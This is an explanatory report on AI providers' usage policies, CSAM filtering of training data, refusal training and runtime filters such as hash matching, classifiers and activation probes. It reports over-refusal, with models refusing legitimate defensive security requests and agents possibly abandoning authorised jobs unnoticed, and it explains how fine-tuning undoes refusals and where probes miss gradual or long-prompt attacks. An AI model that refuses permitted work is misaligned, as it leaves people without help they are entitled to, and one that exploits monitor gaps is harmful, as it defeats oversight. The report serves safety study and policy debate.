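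Other wording became narrower, which leaves more room for serious fiction and journalism. The 2024 policy forbade customers to "facilitate or depict" child abuse of any form. Read literally, that covered a novel in which a father beats his son. The current version bans only facilitating it. The 2024 policy also banned all content depicting sexual violence, while the current one bans promoting, trivialising or glorifying it.

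### Companies that build on a model

Many people use a model through another company's product and may never read the model provider's terms. Suppose the software firm from the earlier example sells an office agent built on Claude. Anthropic's policy still binds the firm, the business that buys the agent and the employee who uses it. Each user is responsible for the agents they "build or deploy", including what those agents do through browsers, tools and connected systems.

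In *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a German guide for product teams, Cornelißen (2026) concludes that a company cannot excuse itself by saying the agent acted on its own. The same rules apply to companies that buy access to Claude through Amazon or Google. Cornelißen also warns that customers and a company's own lawyers can now hold the company to Anthropic's written rules.

Anthropic's policy goes well beyond criminal law. It bans fraudulent content and abusive debt collection, and it makes the debt collector whose agent emailed people from an invented court responsible for the agent's actions. Anthropic would therefore not have to prove that the collector intended to deceive anyone. It could close the account, but that would not help the people who had already paid.

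For child safety, Anthropic requires developers of any size to put appropriate safeguards in their own products. It reasons that developers can best address the risks because they control a product's design and know who uses it. It does not prescribe a particular vendor or system. Anthropic also monitors use of its API, so the developer's safeguards add to Anthropic's own.

The wording of OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* goes further. It makes developers responsible for "ensuring" that their users comply with applicable laws, including those against child sexual abuse. No developer can ensure that every user obeys the law, so the clause mainly makes developers bear the consequences if users break it.

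OpenAI once required developers to submit their applications to it for review. According to its policy changelog, it stopped making them wait for approval in October 2022 and stopped requiring registration two weeks later, saying it would rely on automated and manual monitoring instead. Since 20 November 2026, it has required prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models, but not for ordinary applications that use a model for their own features.

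Passing duties down the chain can leave the company at the top unable to single out an abusive user. If the stranger builds his fake login page with the software firm's office agent, Anthropic may see only the firm's account. Suspending that account could cut off all the firm's honest customers, while the stranger could move to another product. Often only the developer can remove one user without affecting the others, so it needs to keep records linking each agent's actions to the person who ordered them.

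### When a customer's lawful work breaks the terms

A customer may have a lawful reason to do something that the terms forbid, but the policies themselves give the customer no right to an exception. OpenAI accepts that some prohibited uses benefit society, and it may grant exceptions to "specific partners" after reviewing the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. Each exception applies only to that partner, use and set of conditions.

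*Expanding access to Claude for government* says Anthropic can similarly write exceptions to its usage policy into contracts with "carefully selected government agencies". *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gives the analysis of foreign intelligence as an example. Anthropic's bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons, censorship and domestic surveillance still apply to these agencies.

Government customers can also pressure a provider. In February 2026, after Anthropic kept its usage limits, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. ConductAtlas (2026) noted that federal procurement officers might face restrictions or closer scrutiny when buying Anthropic's products. A freelance security tester who disagrees with a rule has no comparable influence and can usually only apply for an exception or use a different model.

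Independent researchers can violate a platform's terms by testing whether a model will produce phishing emails. Anthropic forbids deliberately bypassing its safeguards without prior authorisation. SpaceXSI allows it only for members of an official red team and people with its written consent. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" but does not define the phrase, so researchers cannot tell how much ordinary testing it covers.

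The US Justice Department's policy of declining to prosecute good-faith security researchers does not stop a provider from closing their accounts. A provider could then prevent critical research by withholding permission. Providers understandably want notice, since a researcher's attempts to get past a filter can look exactly like a criminal's. But requiring researchers to register in advance would solve that problem without letting providers choose which critics may test their systems.

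### Are the rules too broad?

Critics of broad private rules can point out that a provider may ban speech that a democratic government could not. The American First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies. Anderegg could rely on it to have a possession charge dismissed, but it would not have helped him against a provider that closed his account. When only a few companies offer the most capable models, their rules, which nobody voted for, can affect what people write and study almost as much as legislation does.

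Anthropic's rules on political content show that such rules can block useful work. Its 2024 policy banned using Claude to promote any political candidate, party or issue, which the company considered appropriate because the risks to elections were unknown. In 2025, Anthropic acknowledged users' complaints that this limited policy research, civic education and political writing, and it narrowed the ban mainly to deception, disruption and voter targeting. According to Cornelißen, in 2026 it also dropped its blanket ban on personalised appeals to voters.

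That history partly supports both sides. The broad rule did stop lawful work, but Anthropic listened to complaints and narrowed it within about 15 months, which is faster than legislatures usually move. But the change depended entirely on Anthropic's willingness, and a company can tighten its rules just as quickly.

Providers say they aim for a balance. Anthropic wants its policy to enable beneficial uses while reducing potential harm. OpenAI's *We’re updating our Usage Policies* says the company revises its rules to keep them from being "overly restrictive" and to strengthen protections for users. These statements do not explain why the rules should be stricter than the law, but there are practical reasons why they often are.

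One reason for using a single rule is that a provider serves customers in many countries with the same model. If it followed each country's definition of CSAM exactly, it would have to determine where every user was and whether a drawing was realistic enough to be illegal there. A single ban on sexualising anyone under 18 is easier to apply and much safer for the company. It also blocks little lawful speech that many people would defend, provided reviewers distinguish sexualising a child from writing seriously about abuse.

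Another reason is that the provider cannot check what customers tell it. A rule that allowed fake login pages for staff training would soon attract criminals who claimed to be training staff. Refusing does more harm here than with CSAM, because the training is useful and many companies do it. A better rule would let a company prove that it controls the domain it wants to copy, for example by placing a code from the provider on its own website. Honest security teams could do this in minutes, but the stranger would need access to the company's website.

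Providers may also be trying to limit their own liability, especially under laws as vague as Britain's section 3A. A company that permits every request it believes is legal risks a court interpreting the law more strictly. That is a reason to forbid some lawful requests for dangerous code, but it does little to justify banning harmless practical jokes or research into whether the company's own safeguards work.

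## How are models trained not to produce prohibited content?

To keep a model from producing prohibited content, AI developers can remove related material from its training data or train it to decline certain requests. Removing data suits abuse images, which software can often recognise. Preventing phishing and malware depends more on refusal training, because a fraudulent email uses the same language as an honest one. Both safeguards are easier to undo once people can download a model and change it.

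### Finding abuse images in training data

Developers train image generators on billions of captioned pictures collected from the web. That is too many to check by eye, so they use hash matching to look for known abuse images. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, since changing a single pixel changes the hash. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also finds resized or compressed copies.

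The best-known search of this kind was of LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned images. The non-profit LAION compiled the list, and developers used parts of it to train the Stable Diffusion image generators. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) combined both types of hash with classifiers and a search for images that closely resembled known ones. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers viewed no abuse images. They reported matches to the authorities' clearing house in the United States, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible.

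404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the dataset had contained more than 3,000 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations verified 1,008 of them, or about one in every 5.8 million of the dataset's links.

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version the following August. LAION (2024) says it compared the dataset's hashes with 16.2 million from the IWF and the Canadian centre, and with a shorter list from Thiel, so its staff never had to open a link. It removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead. It also removed about 65 million others because a classifier rated them very likely unsafe and their text contained suspicious keywords.

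LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, but the figure covers only images that the child-protection organisations knew about. The matching also detected only exact copies, so a resized copy of a picture on the IWF's list would have stayed in the dataset unless Thiel's search had found it. The IWF's 2.2 million hashes matched just 18 links, while Thiel's 3,114 hashes matched 1,714, probably because Thiel had found those images in the dataset itself.

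Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on it. The Stanford report recommended that developers stop distributing those models where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reported that the AI company Runway had removed an older image model from the hosting site Hugging Face.

### Why removing abuse images is not enough

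A model can draw a penguin playing the cello without having seen one, because it has learned about penguins and cellos separately. In the same way, it may be able to produce CSAM by combining what it has learned about children and about adult pornography, even if developers have removed all CSAM from its training data.

The non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human therefore went beyond hash matching in the principles they drew up with AI companies. In *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, Thorn asks developers to avoid sources known for abuse material, scan what they collect, and remove and report any CSAM. It also asks them to keep pictures, videos and voice recordings of children out of any training dataset that contains adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the principles. In *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, Stability AI makes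 the same commitment for its image, video and audio models and promises annual progress reports from 2025.

A developer can follow this advice by removing either images of children or sexual images from the training data. Sexual content is hard to define, and one series of models trained without most explicit images could still produce them. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) therefore tested removing images of children. They compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in captioned images. The best detected 93.9% of the images with children but wrongly flagged 35% of those without. In a dataset of billions, the missed 6% would be millions of images.

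The researchers then trained image models with and without the filter. They could not lawfully generate CSAM, so they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for the forbidden combination. They calculated how many attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. The filtered models needed at most 12, which means more than one attempt in five succeeded. The children in these models' pictures did look older, about 15 on average instead of 7 or 8.

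The filter also had side effects. The filtered models drew mothers as older women, and one of them had more trouble drawing a playground.

Creţu and colleagues concluded that current filters for images of children give limited protection to models that stay on a company's servers and none to open-weight models. Their tests used glasses as a stand-in for sexual content. Glasses are simpler to add to a picture, and the test models were small, so the exact numbers may not carry over to CSAM. But they expect filtering to work less well on larger datasets, because the filters would miss more pictures of children.

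Filtering text has been more durable. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models whose developers removed text about hazardous biology before training. The models resisted attempts to teach them the subject through up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of further training, and they kept their general abilities. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls strict data filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. Undoing it takes orders of magnitude more computing power than undoing safeguards added after the main training.

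How well data removal works may depend on how much a model would have to relearn. A technical field contains many facts that depend on one another, while an image model that can already draw adults has much less to relearn. Data removal is therefore a poor safeguard against phishing, because a model that can write a genuine bank email can already do nearly everything needed to write a fake one.

### Teaching a model to refuse

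Refusal training begins after a model has learned to write. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the process at OpenAI for models that reason before they answer:

1. OpenAI writes a policy for each category of sensitive request, stating which answers are safe.
2. A model receives a request together with the policy, reasons about the rules and writes an answer.
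3. A second model discards answers that break the policy.
4. OpenAI trains the new model on the remaining examples but leaves the policy out of the requests, so the model learns to apply the rules from memory.
5. The new model then answers many more requests, and a scoring system rewards the better answers, which makes similar answers more likely in future.

The older form of this training rewarded models based on whether they refused correctly. That works for openly malicious requests, but it makes the response to an ambiguous request depend too much on wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 model gave a full answer to a technical question about igniting fireworks that sounded like an engineering exercise, but refused a slightly more suspicious request for the same information.

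Refusals also spread to harmless requests. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), this happens because learning to refuse a harmful request makes a model more likely to refuse others that it processes in a similar way. In the early and middle stages of training, the probability of refusing an entirely normal request reached about 10%. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that over-refusal persists even in models trained with correct labels.

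### What over-refusal costs defenders

This particularly affects security work, because people who defend a network have to talk about attacks. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defended live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, including 30.5% of those containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. They refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis.

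Saying that the work was authorised made the models more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers reworded the refused requests to leave it out, the refusal rate for that group of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This suggests that mentioning authorisation caused some of the refusals, though the students may also have mentioned it mostly when asking for riskier things. Criminals often claim to be authorised, so the models may have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign.

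All three models in the study date from 2024, and the researchers counted vague answers as refusals, so the rates for current models may be quite different. The problem could still be serious for agents. A bank that sets up an agent to test its servers would naturally state in the instructions that it has permission. If the model refuses halfway through, the agent may leave the job unfinished without anyone noticing.

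*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests relying less on what users say about themselves. Developers would weigh how much an answer contributes to an attack, and how dangerous that attack is, against how much the answer helps defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests. They would also consider the request's technical complexity.

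Developers do not have to accept frequent over-refusal as the price of safety. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it answered harmful ones unsafely. These four models show how widely the results varied on one test:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
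|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata refused two in five harmless requests and was still less safe than Qwen, which refused fewer than one in a hundred. The test covered many sensitive subjects, so the figures do not measure performance on phishing or malware specifically.

Training a given model harder to refuse harmful requests may still come with more refusals of harmless ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) often found this trade-off. Adding harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones to the training data helped reduce both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. On one test, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 84.55% to 9.70%, and the model refused fewer harmless requests than it did with other training data.

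### Judging the answer as well as the request

OpenAI now trains its models with a method it calls safe-completion, which scores each answer by what it would help someone do. The reward is r = h × s, where h measures helpfulness and s measures safety, each from 0 to 1.

Suppose the bank's security tester asks how attackers exploit a known flaw. With invented scores, a complete attack program might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might get 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. An explanation of how to find and repair the flaw might get 0.7 and 1, for the highest reward, 0.7. The model therefore learns to give the most useful answer that is still safe. However, OpenAI wants the model to refuse even general information to someone who states a clear intention to cause harm.

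To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one to refuse and one with safe-completion. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. The safe-completion model's share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower. Reviewers found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. In a separate, automatically graded comparison, GPT-5 was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use requests, although the two models differ in many other ways.

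These are OpenAI's tests of its own method, and outside research is less encouraging. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks, with several wordings of each ambiguous request. On average, a model answered every wording safely for only 53% of the tasks. For another 25%, a small change in wording determined whether the answer was safe.

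When the models stayed on the risky topic but kept to generalities, 58% of their answers were still unsafe, compared with 19% when they turned the request into a safer task and answered that concretely. For example, the tester might get a checklist for repairing the server instead of an outline of the attack. OpenAI's policy allows many general overviews, so the two research teams partly disagree about what counts as safe.

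Uppaal and colleagues also asked the models separately how they should handle the requests they had answered unsafely. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI trained with safe-completion, often recognised that it should limit or refuse help, but had given unsafe details anyway. More training in recognising dangerous requests would not fix that problem. The test requests were artificial and another AI model graded the answers, so small differences between models mean little.

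### When anyone can download the model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check each request and answer with separate filters. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without those filters. They can also train it further, which can reverse its refusals because refusal is learned behaviour.

Extra training can also undo the effect of filtering the training data. In the study by Creţu and colleagues, after a short period of extra training, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones to produce the test image. The researchers also simulated perfect filtering by choosing a cartoon character created after an older model was trained. At first they could not get the model to draw the character, but after extra training on pictures of it, 87 of 100 images showed the character wearing glasses, as requested.

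Offenders adapt models in this way to make CSAM. Some target children who have already suffered abuse, and the IWF has found models made in the likeness of 128 named victims. According to the British government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, offenders also sell adapted models to one another at a significant profit.

A model's original training data can make it more attractive to offenders. A case study about Thorn from the non-profit Partnership on AI (2024) describes one older open-weight image model as a "uniquely high risk". Its training data included CSAM, as well as both explicit images of adults and ordinary images of children.

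Developers can act most effectively before release, while they still have the only copy of the model. Removing CSAM from an image model's training data, and keeping images of children separate from sexual content, makes it harder to produce abuse images with the model, though a determined offender could still do so.

Sites that host models can limit their spread after release. Thorn advises these sites to assess models before hosting them and to refuse any optimised for making CSAM. If a general model can produce CSAM, the site should not host it until its developer has added safeguards. Where that is impractical, the site can run the model on its own servers, with filters, instead of offering it for download. Thorn also keeps a list of hashes of known problem models. As with images, a hash may fail to identify an altered copy.

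Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel called on legitimate platforms to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion for download, particularly those without safeguards. Removing these versions makes them harder to find but does not delete the copies people already have. Police can pursue people who make and trade adapted models. Once Britain's offence covering generators of child sexual abuse images is in force, police there will be able to do so without finding any images.

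### Should the original developer be responsible?

The original developer chooses the training data and decides whether to publish the weights, which nobody can recall afterwards. If an image model was trained on unchecked data, publishing it leaves other people to deal with the consequences. Some of the risks were also foreseeable. Before Stanford researchers confirmed that LAION's datasets contained CSAM, LAION's leaders had discussed that possibility in public chats, which 404 Media found.

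But a developer cannot prevent an offender from retraining a model on abuse images, although it may forbid this. The cartoon experiment suggests that even perfect data cleaning would not stop it. If developers were liable for every later adaptation, few could safely publish a model that generates images of people.

A rule that discouraged openness would also hinder safety research. Thiel could search LAION-5B because it was public, but outsiders cannot inspect training data that companies keep secret. More abuse images might therefore go undiscovered in private datasets.

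Under Recital 12 of the European Union's regulation, an open-source provider needs adequate safeguards before release, as other providers do. The allowance for open-source models applies only to corrections after release, which must be reasonable for the system, "including its release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". A provider that cannot recall its model might reasonably withdraw the download, warn hosting sites and fix the problem in the next version.

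That allowance does little to help a provider whose only safeguard was a filter that users could switch off, since switching off a filter is hardly a "significant technical modification". Someone who retrains the model on abuse images can be prosecuted for possessing the images as well as for what the new model produces.

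## How do filters check requests and outputs while a system runs?

Filters can check an uploaded file, the user's request, the model's internal activity, an unfinished answer and the finished one. Known illegal images are the easiest to catch, because software can compare each file with a list of them. For new material, a filter has to estimate how likely it is to be forbidden. Violations are rare, so most of a single filter's alarms can be false, and companies often use two filters in sequence for this reason.

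### Two requests, check by check

Take the earlier example of the employee who uploads a colleague's photograph and asks for a sexual picture of her, using an office agent that relies on another company's image service. If the two companies run every kind of check, the request meets them in this order:

1. **Uploaded file.** Software compares the photograph's fingerprint with lists of known illegal images. It is an ordinary holiday picture, so nothing matches.
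2. **Prompt.** A classifier scores the employee's words. This is the best chance to stop the request, because the employee has said what the picture is for and who is in it.
3. **Internal signals.** While the agent's language model processes the request, a small program called a probe looks for patterns in the model's calculations that tend to accompany harmful requests.
4. **Partial output.** If the request reaches the image service, a classifier can examine the picture before it is complete and stop the process.
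5. **Finished output.** Another classifier checks the final picture for nudity before anyone receives it.

The same checks apply to a text request, but they work differently. Suppose a bank's security tester attaches some code and asks for a program that tests whether a server has a known flaw. A fingerprint can show whether the attached code is an exact copy of known malware. The prompt classifier must distinguish a security test from an attack, though both use the same vocabulary. A probe can then score every word the model reads or writes, while a second classifier checks the answer in batches as the model generates it. A final check covers the finished program before the tester receives it or the agent runs it.

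These filters work separately from refusal training, so they can still stop an answer that the model should have declined to give.

### How hash matching works

Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) explains how to make a simple perceptual hash, the kind of fingerprint that still matches after small changes to a picture:

1. Convert the picture to shades of grey and shrink it.
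2. Divide it into a grid of five squares by five.
3. Average the brightness of each square.
4. Write 1 or 0 for each square, depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average of all the squares.
5. Join the digits together.

Ofcom's example picture produces the fingerprint 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. Software compares two such fingerprints by counting the positions where their digits differ. This count is called the Hamming distance. If someone saves the picture at a lower quality and one square changes from slightly dark to slightly bright, the distance is 1 out of 25. The fingerprints of two unrelated pictures would differ in about half the positions if their digits were random.

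The service decides how small the distance must be to count as a match. A higher limit finds more altered copies but produces more false matches. Real fingerprints are longer, which makes accidental matches less likely. Meta's PDQ uses 256 digits. Unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of them on average, and a difference of 30 or fewer is good evidence of a match. For videos, a version of Microsoft's PhotoDNA makes fingerprints of individual frames.

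The fingerprint records a picture's arrangement of light and dark, not what it shows. Ofcom explains that two similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not. A newly generated abuse image has its own arrangement, so its fingerprint will normally be far from every fingerprint on the list, even if the image shows a child who appears in hundreds of listed images. Matching can find copies of the new image only after somebody has identified it and added its fingerprint.

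Hash matching is still useful to an AI service because it can catch a user who uploads a known abuse image and asks for a new version. Social networks rely on it heavily. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of platforms' transparency data, lists only Apple, Quora and possibly Omegle as not scanning users' uploads with perceptual hashes.

The method also works for intimate images of adults if victims help to build the list. StopNCII holds fingerprints of pictures that victims have supplied. According to Digital Watch's *UK regulator updates online safety guidance on AI-generated intimate imagery*, Ofcom is recommending that certain platforms use hash matching for illegal intimate images, and named StopNCII as a suitable source. Ofcom expected the new codes to take effect in autumn 2026 if Parliament approved them. Hash matching could stop a fake picture from spreading,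 but it cannot prevent the creation of a new one because victims can only supply pictures that already exist.

A company that uses one of these lists has to trust whoever compiled it, because it often cannot check the original images for mistakes without committing a crime by possessing them. Ofcom adds that no known method converts a list from one type of fingerprint to another, so a company that adopts a better type may have to start a new list if it doesn't have the originals.

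Researchers have reconstructed rough versions of pictures from their perceptual hashes, or fingerprints. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* therefore raises the possibility that PhotoDNA fingerprints are an encoded form of CSAM. If so, holding them would be illegal too, even though the lists of fingerprints exist to help companies remove the material.

### Classifiers for new images

Developers train an image classifier on labelled pictures, some that belong to a category and some that do not, and adjust it until it scores the first group higher. It can then score a picture that nobody has seen before.

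CSAM is illegal to possess, so a start-up cannot collect it to train a filter unless local law makes an exception. Most companies therefore depend on tools from the few organisations that have found a lawful way to build them. These tools include Google's Content Safety API, which can detect previously unknown CSAM, and Thorn's classifiers.

A developer can avoid the problem by combining two classifiers that it can train lawfully. One learns to recognise sexual content from pictures of adults, and the other learns to recognise children from ordinary photographs. The service blocks a picture if both classifiers give it a high score.

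The second classifier is the weak point. If its error rates matched those of the best child detector that Creţu and colleagues tested, a service that allowed adult pornography would block about a third of it by mistake and still let some CSAM through. People close to 18 would be especially hard to judge, because appearance does not prove age.

A service that bans all sexual images doesn't need to estimate anyone's age. It can block every picture that scores high for nudity, including fake nudes of adults such as the employee's colleague. This also blocks nude pictures that people such as art teachers and doctors use lawfully.

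OpenAI checks images during generation as well as before and after it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says a tool called Safety Reasoner evaluates the output of the company's image generator and Sora 2 video model step by step and blocks unsafe results in real time. The announcement gives no error rates for those checks, so outsiders cannot tell how much forbidden material gets through.

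### Fixed categories and written policies

The traditional text classifier works like the image classifier. Staff label thousands of messages under a set of rules, and the classifier learns to tell permitted messages from the rest. It isn't given the rules and, as OpenAI explains, has to infer them from the labelled examples. Such a classifier is fast and cheap to run, but the company has to train it again whenever a rule changes.

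In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that check text against a written policy the developer supplies. The model returns a decision along with its reasoning about how the policy applies. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy.

This flexibility would help with fake login pages. A developer could write a rule that forbids them unless the customer has proved that it controls the domain, and include the result of that check with each request. A traditional classifier would need many new examples to learn the exception.

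The models' published scores are modest. In one test, OpenAI applied several policies at once to each message and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model was correct on 46.3% of messages and the smaller one on 43.6%. Safety Reasoner, the internal tool both models are based on, was correct on 52.2%.

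This is a strict measure. If a test applied ten policies and a model judged each one correctly 93% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all ten right on only 48% of messages. On two public moderation tests, the larger model had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3%. F1 combines the share of flagged messages that break a policy with the share of violations the model catches. If both shares were 80%, F1 would also be 80%.

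These were general moderation tests, and OpenAI published no separate figures for how well the models classify phishing, malware or sexual text about children. It did publish scores for sexual content about minors, but those measure how the models respond when used as chatbots. Both models read only text, so they could check the employee's request but not the resulting picture.

Reasoning about every message is slow and takes a lot of computing power. In some launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, it first uses small, fast classifiers to find the relevant messages, then sends only those to Safety Reasoner. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than a model reading the policy. A company with a stable rule and plenty of examples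 may therefore do better with such a classifier.

### Signals inside the model

A language model turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the request or answer is harmful. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

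Probes need little extra computation because they reuse what the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

Google has put probes in the public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that simple designs did badly on long prompts. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of harmful requests in very long prompts, because a few suspicious words barely changed an average over hundreds of thousands of harmless ones. The researchers preferred a probe that scores every run of ten tokens and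 uses the highest score.

They compared that probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they asked to read each prompt and decide whether it was harmful:

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmful requests missed in short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
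| Harmful requests missed in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Harmful requests missed in conversations that turned malicious gradually | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The probe was about as accurate overall at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Both made far more mistakes on security questions than on ordinary coding, so the bank's tester would be much more likely to trigger a false alarm than a colleague building the bank's website. These probes examined only prompts, so they would miss harm that first appeared in an answer.

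*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer probe that also checks answers, built for Reflection AI's large model Beam. It keeps a running memory of the conversation and updates its score at every token. The researchers trained it on more than a million labelled passages from agents' work, so it could learn which part of a session was harmful. When trained on labels for whole sessions, it had been much worse at finding the harmful passage.

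They tested two settings, which they had chosen to flag at most 1% or 5% of harmless sessions in a separate set of data. The stricter limit on false alarms cost the probe a large part of its detection rate:

| Result | 1% setting | 5% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages detected | 65.0% | 93.1% |
| Harmless test sessions flagged | 0.98% | 5.44% |
| Harmless coding sessions from another source flagged | 0.09% | 0.56% |

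At the 5% setting, Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model given the same passages, detected 72.7%. But on single requests outside a longer session, the language models tested raised fewer false alarms than the probe at similar detection rates, so a probe's advantage depends on the kind of traffic it checks.

Detection can also come late. In 66% of the 2,828 harmful test sessions, the first alert came before or during the first harmful passage. In 28% it came afterward, and in 6% there was no alert. A late alert on a chatbot may still stop the rest of an answer, but an agent may already have run the harmful code.

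### Checking an answer as the model writes it

Most chatbots show an answer while the model is still writing it. If a filter checked only the finished answer, the user could read all of it before the check, unless the service held it back. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers therefore checked the answer as the model wrote it.

Constitutional classifiers are named after a written "constitution", a list of what is allowed and forbidden in a subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that Anthropic used the list to generate large numbers of artificial examples, then trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. According to Anthropic, the system cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

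Checking requests and answers separately left a gap, because some answers look harmless without the request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It was more robust but took 50% more computation, so they then added first checks that need less. In the final version, a probe examines all traffic. When its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

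| System | Computing cost, compared with separate classifiers | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attack attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

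The saving in cost is clear, but the improvement in robustness between the last two rows is less certain because it rests on few findings: testers found five serious weaknesses in one system and one in the other. The final system also refused slightly more real requests than the previous version. All the robustness tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they do not show how well the same design would detect phishing or sexual text about children.

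A probe can give a false alarm because of a single odd word. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on the average score over 16 tokens, and it keeps a running average of the scores when in use. This delays detection slightly, because several suspicious tokens may have to appear before the average is high enough to trigger an alarm.

Companies also have to decide whether an answer should wait for the filter. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that can run a probe inline or asynchronously. An inline probe is part of the process that generates the answer, so it can end the request before the next token. An asynchronous probe runs alongside that process and adds no delay, but it only observes. In speed tests, Alfano and colleagues released each token only after the probe had scored it. With 64 users at once and a separate processor for the probe, the system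 produced 0.6% less text. When the probe shared a processor with the model, the system produced 4.8% less, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

If an inline probe takes too long, the system can let the answer through ("fail open") or stop it ("fail closed"). Failing closed makes sense for a picture that may show a child, since the user can try again later. For an agent writing ordinary business emails, a company might reasonably fail open and check the emails again before sending them.

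A filter can only check traffic that reaches it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rated its models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. The classifiers' published error rates do not cover those 133 million exchanges.

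### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are violations. These figures are invented, but violations are rare on most services. The first filter catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the lawful requests. A second, more careful filter then examines the flagged requests, keeping 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | Violations | Lawful requests |
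|---|---|---|
| Received | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| After the first filter | 95 | about 10,000 |
| After the second filter | about 90 | about 100 |

The first filter correctly passes about 99.9% of lawful requests, yet fewer than one in 100 of its alarms is true. If the service blocked everything it flagged, it would stop 95 violations but also refuse about 10,000 people who had made lawful requests. After the second filter, nearly half of the alarms are true, but the service misses about ten violations instead of five.

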